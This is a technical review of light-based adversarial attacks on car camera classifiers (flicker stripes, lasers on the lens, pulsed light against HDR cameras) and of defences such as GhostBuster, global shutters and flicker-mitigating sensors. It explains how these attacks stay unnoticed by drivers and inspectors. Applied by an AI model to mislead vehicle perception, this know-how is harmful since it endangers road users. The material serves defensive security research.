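The formula for a pixel gives the amount. In the earlier example, the lamp's average contribution was half as large as the ambient light, so the sign would look 50% brighter than it does without the lamp. If the lamp's average matched the ambient light, the sign would look twice as bright. Stronger stripes require more added light, so to keep the added light below a tenth of the ambient light, the attacker has to accept stripes that vary by less than about 10% above and below the average.

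Illuminated signs are common, so someone who notices the extra light has no reason to connect it with a camera. The light also looks the same as a steady lamp of the same average brightness. A coloured lamp might attract more attention if its colours do not average to white, because it would tint the object.

The equipment can also be visible, since the light source needs a clear path to the object or lens it targets. The display by Kühr and colleagues sits on the sign itself and consists of rotating blades that carry LEDs. Its makers say that it looks transparent while it spins and barely covers the sign. That may be enough to keep people in a moving car from noticing it, but someone inspecting the sign up close would find the motor and blades.

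### A calculation about a light aimed at the camera

Stein and Stern tried to establish when people would notice a laser that sends short pulses into a camera lens. They calculated how visible the light would be but did not test it on observers.

The calculation first assumes that the eye responds only to the average power of the pulses, which is far lower than their peak power. It then estimates how the light spreads inside the eye, which depends on the viewing angle, the viewer's age and the amount of pigment in the eye. Finally, it compares the apparent brightness of the source with that of the background, using older measurements of how much contrast people need to detect a small light.

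To measure the effect on a classifier, the researchers placed a coffee mug in front of a laptop camera in a dark room. At the weakest setting they reported, the classifier was wrong in 85% of 254 trials. According to the calculation, only people within 5 degrees of the camera's axis would see the light source. A stronger setting raised the error rate to about 98% and widened that zone to 15 degrees.

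In a car, that zone could include the driver. If the driver's head is half a metre to the side of a camera behind the windscreen, it lies within 5 degrees of the line between the camera and any source more than about six metres away. However, the calculation assumes that the light reaching the viewer's eye is as strong as the light reaching the camera. A narrow beam on the lens might miss the driver's eyes, so the driver could see less than the calculation suggests.

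The assumption about average power may err in the other direction, by underestimating how visible brief flashes are. Greene and Morrison (2026), in *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law*, displayed flickering letters on a panel of red LEDs, with the letters' average brightness matched to the steady background. At 250 hertz, the letters should have disappeared. They nearly did when each bright phase lasted half the cycle, and recognition of outlined letters fell to the level of guessing. But people recognised about 75% of the letters when the same average light came in two-microsecond flashes.

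Greene and Morrison used large patterns in a dim room, so their result does not establish how visible a distant laser would be. But it does undermine the rule the calculation depends on, especially for very brief, intense pulses. The 5-degree and 15-degree limits need to be tested with real viewers before defenders or attackers can rely on them.

### What happens when researchers ask people

Most studies that show observers physical attacks use printed patterns or altered objects. They usually measure whether people find the attack suspicious, not whether they can see it.

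In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made 1,953 judgements of whether single pictures looked natural. They judged pictures with an ordinary adversarial patch to be natural 19.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% for pictures with a pattern disguised as a plausible surface and 77.3% for pictures with only small pixel changes. All three kinds of picture were adversarial, so the study gives no score for clean pictures as a comparison.

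*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) reports a survey of 105 people about computer-generated pictures of traffic cones. One cone was adversarial, with a shape designed to make a vehicle's perception system miss it. Another was normal, and two were broken in ordinary ways. Participants judged the adversarial cone at least as innocent as the normal one. "Invisible" in the title refers to the vehicle's sensors, since people could see the cone.

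People may rely more on lettering than on colour or shape to identify a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study in which 121 people looked at normal and altered signs and reported what each one meant and whether they would expect to see it in daily life. One heavily altered design kept the word "STOP", and 68% still identified it as a stop sign. The researchers avoided asking whether a picture looked malicious, because the question would have made people suspicious.

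Studies of drivers show that the question people are asked affects whether they notice an attack. For *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), 100 people viewed real driving scenes with digitally added patches that looked like dirt on the road. The researchers did not mention security. Even with the most conspicuous patches, fewer than 25% of participants would have taken over the steering before the attack began to affect the car.

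*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), by contrast, asked people whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control, and 80% said they would take control when shown a physical patch. Both the patches and the questions differed, so the gap between 25% and 80% cannot be attributed to either alone. But drivers on an ordinary journey have not been warned to look for abnormal scenes.

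*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) is closer to the subject of light because it studies an attack that uses shadows on the road. Its 60 participants watched simulated drives, believing the study was about weather. The researchers recorded when participants pressed a key, asked afterwards whether they had guessed the real purpose, and excluded those who had. This tests a driver's attention more realistically than asking people to look for an attack.

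Researchers have rarely tested whether observers notice flickering or infrared attacks. Sayles and colleagues infer invisibility from the speed of the flicker, Kühr and colleagues from the wavelength, and Stein and Stern from their calculation. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), which describes an attack using visible reflected light, claims that people have difficulty telling it from natural reflections and offers photographs as evidence.

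Researchers need observers at the scene to test whether people notice fast flicker, because photographs and online surveys cannot reproduce it. A photograph shows the scene as a camera recorded it, with or without stripes depending on the exposure. An ordinary computer screen refreshes 60 times a second, too slowly to reproduce a lamp flickering at 1,000 hertz, and it does not emit the infrared light needed to test whether people see a red glow.

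A useful experiment would show people a real sign lit by either a steady or a flickering lamp of the same average brightness, in daylight and at night. Testing a group that doesn't know the purpose would show what drivers notice, and testing another that knows exactly what to look for would show what a trained inspector could find.

### Why inspection fails

A driver usually sees a symbol on the dashboard, not the frame that the classifier received. If the symbol shows the wrong speed limit, the driver cannot see the stripes in the frame that caused the error. The sign outside looks normal, so the driver is likely to blame the software.

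In the road tests by Guo and colleagues, the whole sign was in view for 22 metres of the approach. A car at 50 km/h would cover that distance in about 1.6 seconds, enough time for a camera to record about 48 frames at 30 frames a second. If the car does not store those frames, an investigator has nothing to examine later.

An inspector who arrives after an attack may find no evidence of it at the scene. Sayles and colleagues point out that the attacker can end the attack by making the lamp steady. The stripes then disappear from the camera's image, but a person at the scene sees no change because the lamp stays on and the object looks the same. Kühr and colleagues can switch their display's LEDs on and off remotely. An image projected onto a surface for a fraction of a second is also gone before anyone can check it.

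The light leaves no trace on the sign, so investigators have to search the surroundings for lamps, power supplies and anything attached to the post. The attacker can remove those as well. Stored frames are more dependable evidence, preferably with the exposure time of each frame, which investigators need to judge what kind of flicker could have caused a given pattern.

### Would a second camera help?

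A person can look for flicker with a phone while the attack is running, but only if the phone's settings are right. For a flickering lamp on an object, the phone needs a rolling shutter, which shows the flicker as stripes, and a short exposure, ideally 1/2000 of a second or less. In dim light, a phone on automatic settings tends to choose a long exposure, which smooths the stripes away. Some cameras also match the exposure to the mains frequency to keep ordinary flicker out of the picture. The user has to override both of these behaviors.

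The inspector should take several pictures at different short exposures, since a single picture taken at 1/1000 of a second would average out a regular 1,000-hertz flicker. The pictures will be dark at dusk, because an exposure of 1/2000 of a second collects only a fortieth of the light that 1/50 does.

With a global shutter, the only sign of flicker might be a change in brightness from one frame to the next.

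The spinning infrared display, by contrast, requires a long exposure. Kühr and colleagues explain that a camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn of the blades. A shorter exposure records only fragments. Their attack therefore works mainly at dawn and night, when cameras use longer exposures. The inspector's camera must also lack an infrared-cut filter to record the light, which then appears red, purple or magenta.

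When light is aimed at a camera's lens, a second camera nearby may not detect it. The laser spot in Stein and Stern's experiment was about 3.5 millimetres wide, so a camera a short distance to one side could lie outside the beam and record nothing unusual. To find such an attack, an inspector using a phone camera would have to hold it where the targeted camera had been.

Even a well-chosen second camera won't reproduce the picture that misled the first. The stripes from a 1,000-hertz flicker repeat every 100 rows on the phone that Sayles and colleagues used, and about every 33 rows on the vehicle camera that Guo and colleagues tested. Stripes in the second picture show that a light is flickering, but dimmed LEDs and lamps on mains electricity also cause stripes.

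## Can software find the stripes and restore the picture?

The stripes are invisible to people at the roadside but obvious in the car's own recording, so software can look for them there. Guo and colleagues built a defence called GhostBuster against their own GhostStripe attack. It works between the detector and the classifier, checking each cropped picture of a sign for stripes. If it finds any, a neural network called the restorer tries to remove them before the crop goes to the classifier. Other crops go straight to the classifier.

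### Looking for rows that change colour together

Because neighbouring rows share most of their exposure, one stripe gives way to the next gradually, over many rows and across the whole width of the sign. GhostBuster searches for these broad, straight borders in five steps:

1. It separates the crop's colour from its brightness and keeps two colour channels, U and V. Roughly speaking, U measures how blue a pixel is and V how red.
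2. In each channel, it subtracts every pixel from the one below it, then does the same in the opposite direction. This produces four pictures of differences.
3. It binarises these pictures, setting every positive difference to 1 and everything else to 0.
4. It correlates each row with a row made up entirely of 1s. In effect, the result is the share of pixels in the row that changed in the same direction. A row counts as part of a border if this score is above 0.85.
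5. It adds up the border rows in all four pictures. If the total exceeds 10% of the crop's height, GhostBuster treats the sign as attacked.

Counting upward and downward changes separately limits the effect of camera noise. Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ slightly even on an evenly coloured surface, but it raises values about as often as it lowers them. In a row of 100 pixels, noise alone would change no more than about half upwards, far short of 85. At the border of a stripe, nearly all of them change in the same direction. If GhostBuster counted every change regardless of direction, noise would register almost everywhere.

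A clean sign usually passes because its colours rarely change across a whole row at once. The letters on a stop sign have many edges, but from one row to the next some pixels get redder while others get paler or stay the same. Printed edges are also sharp, so they take up only a few rows. On a sign 300 rows high, GhostBuster raises an alarm only if it finds more than 30 border rows. With the vehicle camera's exposure at 1/1000 of a second, a single abrupt change in the lamp spreads over about 33 rows, and it counts twice if it affects both colour channels.

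A sign's own long horizontal borders can resemble the border of a stripe. The top edge of a yield sign, for example, spans almost the full width of the crop. GhostBuster therefore discards the results for the top 20% and the bottom 20% of the crop.

### Simulated stripes and real ones

Guo and colleagues also trained a small neural network to detect the attack from examples, without any built-in rule about stripes. They collected 400 clean pictures of signs from their outdoor test site and simulated 400 attacked ones by laying coloured stripes over clean signs. The simulation varied the exposure time, sign size and number of stripes. They used four fifths of the pictures to train the network and set the hand-designed method's thresholds, and kept the rest for testing. They also tested both methods on pictures from their road experiments.

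| | True positives, simulated | False positives, simulated | True positives, road | False positives, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed method | 96.6% | 0% | 95.9% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 100% | 0% | 73.8% | 0% |

The network was perfect on simulated stripes but missed about a quarter of the real attacks, more than six times as many as the hand-designed method. Both had learned only from simulated stripes, but the hand-designed method had just a few thresholds to set, and its main rule follows from how a rolling shutter works, so it also applied to real stripes. The network had to find its own rule, and any rule that separated the simulated pictures from the clean ones would have worked in training. Guo and colleagues attribute the network's drop in performance to differences between simulated and real conditions.

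The perfect score does not rule out this problem, because the test pictures came from the same simulation as the training pictures. The test was also small, with roughly 80 pictures of each kind, so even with no false alarms among the clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

The road results do not prove that hand-designed rules are better in general. The network raised no false alarms on the road, so a lower alarm threshold might have caught more attacks without causing too many false alarms. Training it on real attacked pictures would probably have helped too, but Guo and colleagues point out that collecting enough of them under varied conditions takes a lot of work.

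The evidence for an earlier detector has the same weakness. Köhler and colleagues added a few layers to an object-detection network so that it could also recognise the bands from their laser attack. The four versions they tried were 98.8% to 99.6% accurate on 3,560 test frames and added almost nothing to the processing time. The bands came from a real surveillance camera, but the researchers pasted them onto driving videos for both training and testing, and GhostBuster's network had performed just as well at that stage.

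### Removing the stripes

GhostBuster's restorer is a CycleGAN, a type of neural network that learns to convert pictures from one style to another. Training uses two generators, one that turns striped signs into clean ones and one that adds stripes to clean signs. Each generator is trained against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

This competition alone would reward any picture that looks like a clean sign, even one of the wrong sign. The training therefore adds a penalty if a picture does not return to its original form after passing through both generators. This encourages the network to preserve the sign's shapes while changing its colours. A CycleGAN does not need pictures of the same view with and without stripes, which would be hard to collect from a moving car. After training, GhostBuster keeps only the generator that removes stripes.

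Guo and colleagues tested the restorer on road pictures that the classifier had misread because of the stripes. After restoration, the classifier read 70.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that slight remaining distortions caused the other errors. Restoring pictures of clean signs changed their tint, but the classifier still read all of them correctly, so an unnecessary restoration does little harm.

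If the detector catches 95.9% of the misread signs and the restorer corrects 70.8% of those, together they fix about 68% of the errors and leave nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the signs the detector misses are no easier or harder to restore than the ones it catches.

The results for whole drives are consistent with that estimate. Guo and colleagues ran GhostBuster on the recordings from their road tests, in which the attack had misled the classifier in most frames. With the defence, the share of misread frames was:

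- zero in 5.8% of drives
- below 10% in 27.4% of drives
- below 20% in 52.9% of drives

In the other 47.1% of drives, the classifier still misread at least a fifth of the frames. The improvement is large, but a car that stores a sign after a few matching readings in a row could store the wrong one.

Speed is less of a problem. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in autonomous vehicles, the detector took 7.7 milliseconds on average and the restorer 16.7. Together they took 24.4 milliseconds, less than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 34 centimetres in 24.4 milliseconds. The computer may have other work to do, but Guo and colleagues note that the restorer can skip frames because a sign's meaning does not change as the car approaches.

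### Software that removes ordinary flicker

Recent software removes the bands that mains lighting leaves in photographs more thoroughly than older methods did. This work also confirms that realistic training data matters. For BurstDeflicker, Qu and colleagues tested an earlier CycleGAN that other researchers had trained on simulated flicker, and it had little effect on severe banding. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely its output matched clean photographs, rose from 20.4 to 26.4 decibels after they retrained it on their own data, which included real flicker. A gain of 6 decibels means that the typical pixel error halved.

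A single picture often does not contain enough information to remove the bands. A dark area could be a band or an ordinary shadow, and if it is very dark, the detail in it is lost. Taking several pictures in quick succession helps because the bands fall in different places, so an area hidden in one picture may be clear in another. In BurstDeflicker, the same type of network scored 27.3 decibels with one picture, 30.3 with two and 30.6 with three.

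When software uses several frames, it can mistake a moving object for a change in the light and leave a ghostly copy of the object in the picture. Qu and colleagues added moving figures from green-screen footage to their training pictures so that the network could learn to tell motion from changes in the light.

*It Takes Two* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved the score to 31.2 decibels with Flickerformer, a network designed around two properties of flicker. The bands repeat at regular intervals, so the network compares repeating patterns within and between frames. The bands also run along the sensor's rows, so the network detects horizontal and vertical changes separately. It still performs poorly when flicker affects the same part of the scene in every frame, as when a long strip light is dark in all three.

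BurstDeflicker and Flickerformer both tested image quality under ordinary lighting. Neither included attacks or measured whether a classifier could read a sign. *RIFLE* and *VDFP* deal with bands on screens, not on lit objects. None of these scores therefore measures performance against adversarial stripes.

The multi-frame methods also may not work as well against GhostStripe, because they benefit from bands that move. GhostStripe keeps its stripes steady on the sign, so three successive frames could have the same stripe in the same place. An attacker's pattern also doesn't have to repeat regularly the way mains flicker does.

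### Should the car trust a restored sign?

Guo and colleagues propose that GhostBuster alert the driver when it detects an attack, and that the restorer supply readings until the driver takes over. This division is sensible because the alarm is more reliable than the restored picture. The detector caught nearly 96% of attacked signs on the road, but the classifier still misread 29% of the restored pictures in the test.

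Restoring a picture can also remove the evidence that something is wrong. Stripes are visible in the original frame, but the restored picture may look like an ordinary sign even when the classifier gives the wrong answer. The car should keep the original frame and mark the new reading as restored, so that the planning software does not treat it like any other reading.

*REVIVE* (2026), which deals with cameras that vandals have covered or dirtied, recommends similar caution. It calls a restored frame "a candidate perception input, not a direct driving command". If confidence in the restoration is low, the car should rely on other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely.

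How much a car should trust a restored sign also depends on what the sign appears to say. If it reads "stop", slowing down is usually safer even if the reading is wrong, although sudden braking has its own risks. If it shows a higher speed limit, the car loses little by ignoring it. The car could therefore drive more cautiously because of a restored sign, but it should not drive less cautiously on that evidence alone.

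Software can also discard the damaged data instead of repairing it. Domeke and colleagues tried this against their pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras, which merge several exposures into one picture. Their software compares the brightness of each exposure with normal or recent values, leaves out one that looks abnormal and merges the rest. The final picture contains only light that the camera recorded, with nothing added by a generator.

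In 756 simulated night scenes, the software rejected the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. Each test used three exposures and corrupted only the longest, so the results do not cover attacks on several exposures at once. The unoptimised program added about 109 milliseconds, more than three frames at 30 frames a second. It also needs access to the separate exposures, which commercial cameras do not provide.

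### False alarms from ordinary lamps

GhostBuster detects stripes whether or not an attacker caused them, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary flickering lights could set it off. They surveyed an urban area and saw no stripes from road lights on traffic signs, but they do not say how many signs they checked or under what conditions.

The 1.5% false positive rate comes from road tests between 9 am and 5 pm, when daylight overwhelms most street lamps, so it may not hold at night. A lamp may then supply much of the light on a sign, which makes any flicker stronger relative to the steady light.

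Slow mains flicker may be less of a problem than fast LED flicker. A lamp that flickers 100 times a second produces one cycle every 333 rows on the vehicle camera that Guo and colleagues used, so even a nearby sign would show only a gradual change from top to bottom. If the light shifts a colour value by 30 levels over half a cycle, or about 167 rows, the value changes by less than a fifth of a level per row. Most neighbouring pixels would then have the same stored value, and GhostBuster sets equal values to 0. The same shift over 33 rows is nearly one level per row, which is much easier to detect. An LED that pulses several hundred times a second could produce changes closer to that rate.

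Domeke and colleagues expect a similar problem with their defence, because a sudden, harmless change in lighting can also make one exposure inconsistent with the others.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on how the car responds. Guo and colleagues argue that restoring the image of a sign with accidental stripes may be useful, because those stripes can also make the sign harder to recognise. Handing control to the driver because of a street lamp is much more disruptive. A car could restore the image after GhostBuster flags one frame, but alert the driver only after GhostBuster flags several.

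### Attacks that the detector was not designed for

GhostBuster assumes coloured, horizontal stripes on a sign. Guo and colleagues say it might also work against similar patterns from projectors or translucent films, but they do not present it as a general defence against physical attacks.

The detector is less certain to find stripes that change only the brightness. Flickering white light barely affects the U and V channels on a white or grey surface, but it does affect them on a red surface, because a brighter red has a higher V value. The detector might therefore find such stripes on a stop sign but miss them on the white centre of a speed limit sign.

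GhostBuster also examines only a crop of the sign, so it never runs if an attack prevents the first model from locating the sign, as Guo and colleagues did in simulation. A laser aimed at the lens can also hide pedestrians and vehicles, which GhostBuster does not examine. Köhler and colleagues designed their detector to examine the whole frame, so it is better suited to that attack.

The most important gap is that Guo and colleagues do not appear to have tested GhostBuster against adaptive attacks by someone who knew its rules. They evaluated it on recordings of attacks they had designed to mislead the classifier, not to avoid the stripe detector. The 95.9% detection rate therefore applies to an attacker unaware of the detector, as do the results from the bands that Köhler and colleagues used to test theirs.

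An attacker who knew the rules would still be limited. The lamp can make only bands, and fainter colour changes are harder to detect but also have less effect on the classifier. Existing results don't show how well the attack would work under these limits. To find out, researchers would have to redesign the light to evade GhostBuster, repeat the road tests and count the frames in which the sign passes the check but the classifier still misclassifies it.

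## Can a different camera or a separate light sensor remove the effect of flicker?

GhostBuster works on stripes that the camera has already recorded, and it leaves nearly a third of the misread signs uncorrected. A different camera might prevent the stripes. They appear only if the rows collect light at different times and each exposure is too short to average out the flicker, and a camera designer can change either condition.

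### Exposing all the rows together

A global shutter removes the stripes at any exposure time, but flicker can still change the brightness from one frame to the next, as the engineering standards body IEEE (2018) explains in a white paper on automotive cameras. If a flickering lamp makes a sign's pixel values range from 100 to 200, a rolling shutter can record both extremes in one frame. A global shutter with a very short exposure might record the whole sign at 100 in one frame and at 180 in the next.

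A global shutter makes flicker much less useful to an attacker. If the lamp lights the sign evenly, every part brightens by the same factor, so the symbol keeps its shape and its contrast with the background. Some risk remains, because a coloured lamp could tint the whole sign, and IEEE warns that flicker can make a camera's automatic exposure swing up and down. Guo and colleagues recommend global shutters but did not test their attack on one.

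A global shutter can also hide the flicker from software that compares frames. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera that takes 30 frames a second. A lamp flickering at exactly 180 hertz is at the same point in its cycle in every frame, so it looks steady. At 180.5 hertz, it seems to brighten and dim once every two seconds.

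According to Köhler and colleagues, light aimed at the lens of a camera with a global shutter causes ordinary blinding instead of banding. Blinding still harms the picture, but software that compares successive frames can detect it far more easily than banding.

The main objection to a global shutter is cost. It has to store every pixel's charge until the sensor can read it, which takes extra memory in each pixel or a more expensive type of chip. Köhler and colleagues say the cost rises dramatically for existing systems, because they need new cameras. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues give a price.

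### Exposing the rows in random order

Guo and colleagues also mention sensors that expose their rows in a shuffled or random order. The lamp still brightens some rows more than others, but the bright rows are scattered once software has put the rows back in order. On the vehicle camera in their tests, a very short flash reaches about 33 rows at an exposure of 1/1000 of a second. These rows normally form a solid band, but in random order they are spread over all 1,088 rows, and on average only nine fall on a sign 300 rows high.

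The attacker can no longer design the pattern, but the extra light still appears in the picture as fine horizontal noise. Averaging neighbouring rows would weaken the noise but reduce vertical detail. The average of nine neighbouring rows exposed at unrelated times would vary about a third as much as a single row. Leaving the noise in place might not be safe, since Köhler and colleagues point out that vision models rely heavily on fine detail.

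Movement causes more trouble. Suppose an object moves sideways across the picture at 1,000 pixels a second. In the normal order, neighbouring rows start 30 microseconds apart, so the object shifts by only 0.03 pixels between them and its edges lean slightly. In random order, neighbouring rows can start up to 33 milliseconds apart, so the object can shift by as much as 33 pixels between them, which leaves its edges ragged.

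The order would also have to change from frame to frame, since an attacker could learn a fixed order. Guo and colleagues did not test a shuffled sensor, and they note that it would place new demands on manufacturers and raise their costs.

### Longer exposures and motion blur

A longer exposure blends the stripes without requiring a new shutter, but it blurs anything that moves. The blur's length is the object's speed across the picture multiplied by the exposure time. The table gives the blur for an object crossing the picture at 1,000 pixels a second, and the number of rows exposed at once on the vehicle camera that Guo and colleagues used. The last column gives the result of the averaging formula for sine-wave flicker at 1,000 hertz or more.

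| Exposure time | Blur | Rows open at once | Largest share of the swing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 0.5 pixels | 17 | 64% |
| 1/250 s | 4 pixels | 133 | 8% |
| 11 ms | 11 pixels | 367 | 3% |

A blur of half a pixel is negligible. A blur of 11 pixels would wipe out a digit whose strokes are 5 pixels wide.

Signs do not always move that fast. On this camera, a sign three metres to the side of a car travelling at 50 km/h moves across the picture at about 160 pixels a second when it is 32 metres ahead, 1,000 at 13 metres and 1,700 at 10 metres. An 11-millisecond exposure would blur the sign by about 2 pixels at 32 metres and about 18 at 10 metres. Turning makes the blur worse, because a car turning at 10 degrees a second adds about 700 pixels a second to the motion of everything in view.

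A camera could therefore alternate between short and long exposures and use the long ones to read signs that are still far away. If the two gave different readings of a sign, the difference would be a warning. But an exposure of 11 milliseconds collects 22 times as much light as one of 1/2000 of a second, which in daylight would turn much of an ordinary picture white.

### Sensors built for pulsed lamps

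Car makers already need long exposures that work in daylight, because a camera with a short exposure can miss the pulses of an LED traffic light or sign altogether. IEEE's white paper shows two consecutive frames of a junction in which a traffic light is red in one and appears to be off in the next, although a person there would have seen a steady red light.

Sensor designs that prevent this are known as LED flicker mitigation. According to Wittpahl and colleagues, they mainly use a longer exposure. The exposure has to last one full cycle of the lamp to be sure of catching at least one pulse, so about 11 milliseconds is enough for lamps of 90 hertz or more.

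Manufacturers have found several ways to keep such an exposure from overflowing. *Automotive 3 μm HDR Image Sensor With LFM and Distance Functionality* (Velichko, Jasinski and colleagues, 2022) describes a sensor from the chip maker onsemi that offers two of them. In one mode, a small capacitor in each pixel collects the charge that the pixel's light-sensitive part can no longer hold. The sensor reads the charge in both and combines the readings. This covers a brightness range of 120 decibels, or about a million to one, and the paper reports results for exposures of 8 and 16 milliseconds.

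In the other mode, the pixel rapidly switches between collecting and discarding light. It samples the scene over a long period but keeps only a fraction of the light, so even very bright lamps do not overload it. In a related Samsung patent, *HDR image sensor with LFM and reduced Motion Blur* (Bitan and Hamami, 2020), one of the two light-sensitive parts of each pixel collects light in separate fragments, which is meant to reduce motion blur.

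These designs have drawbacks. Fierce Sensors' *Automotive Image Sensor Addresses LED Flicker Mitigation* reports that a sensor from OMNIVISION, another chip maker, has a dynamic range (the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record) of 120 decibels normally but 110 with flicker mitigation switched on. That cuts the ratio to about a third. AutoVision News' *Low-Light Performance, LFM & Small Size* adds that, according to OMNIVISION, some earlier designs were less sensitive in dim light or let signals leak between the parts of a pixel. Newer sensors lose less range. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* describes one that reaches 120 decibels in a single exposure with flicker mitigation.

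### Would flicker mitigation weaken an attacker's stripes?

The averaging that lets a camera capture a flickering traffic light should also blend an attacker's stripes. An 11-millisecond exposure reduces sine-wave flicker above 91 hertz to at most 22% of its original amplitude, and flicker at 1,000 hertz or more to at most 3%. The lamp's average light remains and only makes the sign brighter.

IEEE's working group on automotive cameras, P2020, has a measure that could express the improvement. Its flicker modulation index is

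100 × (highest value − lowest value) / (highest value + lowest value)

The index is 33 for the sign whose values run from 100 to 200. If an 11-millisecond exposure leaves 3% of the swing, the values run from 148.5 to 151.5 and the index falls to 1. In *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, Deegan (2022) considers this index particularly useful for banding in rolling-shutter cameras.

Short pulses are harder to average out than a sine wave. A lamp that gives a brief pulse 333 times a second completes 3.67 cycles during an 11-millisecond exposure, so some rows collect three pulses and others collect four. If the lamp contributes 100 on average and the ambient light contributes another 100, the sign's values still vary between about 182 and 209. Ensuring that every row collects at least one pulse is enough for recognising a traffic light, but the number of pulses can still differ between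 rows.

The mode that samples light in fragments averages only the moments it samples, so flicker synchronized with the sampling might survive. Irregular sampling would reduce that risk. Some designs also use a short exposure for the brightest parts of the scene. The onsemi sensor does this even in its capacitor mode, and a brightly lit sign might fall within the range that exposure covers.

The manufacturers' documents report no tests against an attack, and the P2020 work also deals with ordinary lamps. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamps flickering at 70 to 415 hertz and exposures of 5 or 11 milliseconds. Their results show less modulation at 11 milliseconds, although a sentence in their discussion states the opposite for the modulation index. They also found a serious fault in another proposed measure, meant to show how often a lamp's recorded brightness stays close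 to its expected level.

The finished standard appeared in March 2025, according to Imatest's *IEEE 2020*. It covers flicker, but Electronic Specifier's *What is the IEEE 2020-2024 standard?* describes a flicker test that uses ordinary pulsed LEDs in front of a plain background. A good score would be encouraging, but it would not show that a camera can resist light designed to mislead it. A simple, direct test would be to repeat the GhostStripe road experiment with flicker mitigation switched on and off, and count the misread signs.

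### Why merging several exposures can fail

HDR cameras that merge successive exposures work very well for static scenes but suffer from flicker and motion, according to Velichko and colleagues. *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well* attributes the flicker to the second exposure, which can be shorter than one cycle of a pulsed lamp.

The merging software is designed on the assumption that an exposure ten times as long collects ten times as much light. Suppose the exposures last 50 and 0.8 milliseconds and the ambient light delivers one unit per millisecond. The camera records 50 units and 0.8 units, which correspond to the same scene brightness. If a pulsed lamp also delivers an average of one unit per millisecond, the long exposure collects about 100 units, but a short exposure that falls between two pulses still collects 0.8. The brightness calculated from the long exposure is then about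 twice that calculated from the short one, and the software still has to combine them.

Domeke and colleagues exploited this mismatch in their September 2026 study of eight devices. They placed seven cameras in a dim room with a lamp two metres away and compared the pulses with a steady light of matched strength and with flashes at random frequencies. They called a frame extremely dark if it was at least 80% darker than the comparison.

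| Camera | Extremely dark frames, against steady light | Extremely dark frames, against random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture goes dark intermittently |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than under steady light, with some dark frames against random flashes |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
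| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (single exposure) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

"Extremely dark" here is relative to a picture taken under steady light. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 68.2 under steady light, 11.2 with no lamp and 9.0 under the pulses. The picture with no lamp was 84% darker than the one under steady light, so it would also count as extremely dark. The pulses made the picture only a little darker than the unlit one, but it is surprising that a lamp shining at the camera did not brighten the picture at all.

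The last camera in the table, which Domeke and colleagues included as a comparison, did not merge exposures. Under the pulses, 27.0% of its frames still lost at least half their brightness compared with steady light. Under random flashes, 30.3% did. Very few frames lost 80% or more. This supports the idea that merging makes the worst failures more likely, but the test included only one such camera, so other differences between the devices could also explain the result.

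Results varied on the eighth device, the comma 3X. The traffic cone became darker, but a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, and glare around the lamp was the main problem. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when something stood in the way, but under the pulses it showed neither. The test compared the pulsed lamp with the lamp switched off, so it does not show whether a steady light of the same strength, three metres in front of the camera, would have had the same effect.

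Ambient light severely limits the attack. On the iPhone, the pulses raised the median brightness of the picture by about 60 units in darkness, but lowered it by about 6 at 27 lux and by less than 5 at 239 lux. In simulated daylight, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. At night in simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

### Defences for cameras that merge exposures

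Besides their software that leaves out an abnormal exposure, Domeke and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test.

One option is to shift the start of each frame or exposure by a small random amount, so that pulses at a fixed rate do not keep striking the same exposure. This might also make GhostStripe's stripes move around on the sign, so that the wrong readings would vary from frame to frame. It would not remove the stripes, and it would do little against the targeted version of GhostStripe, which uses a device fitted to the car to detect when each frame begins. The change needs access to the camera's driver or firmware and could disrupt other software that expects frames at regular intervals.

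The other suggestion is to have the camera light the scene itself, with infrared or a visible spotlight, so that the attacker's light makes up a smaller share of the total. Domeke and colleagues consider this useful only in some places and on some hardware. A security camera may have a spotlight that reaches across a porch, but a car's camera would have to light a whole road.

A sensor that covers the full brightness range in one exposure avoids most of the problem. Domeke and colleagues do not expect their attack to work directly on such sensors, though they did not test any. The designs that car makers adopted to capture LED lamps may therefore be safer than sensors that take several exposures in sequence, unless the car makers' designs also take a separate short exposure for the brightest areas.

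### Measuring the flicker with a photodiode

If a camera cannot avoid flicker, a second device could detect it. A photodiode turns light into an electric current and can follow changes far faster than a camera takes frames. A small circuit would measure the current at short intervals and check it for flicker. Köhler, Guo and Domeke and their colleagues did not test a photodiode or an event camera as an attack detector, so the case for using either is based on calculation.

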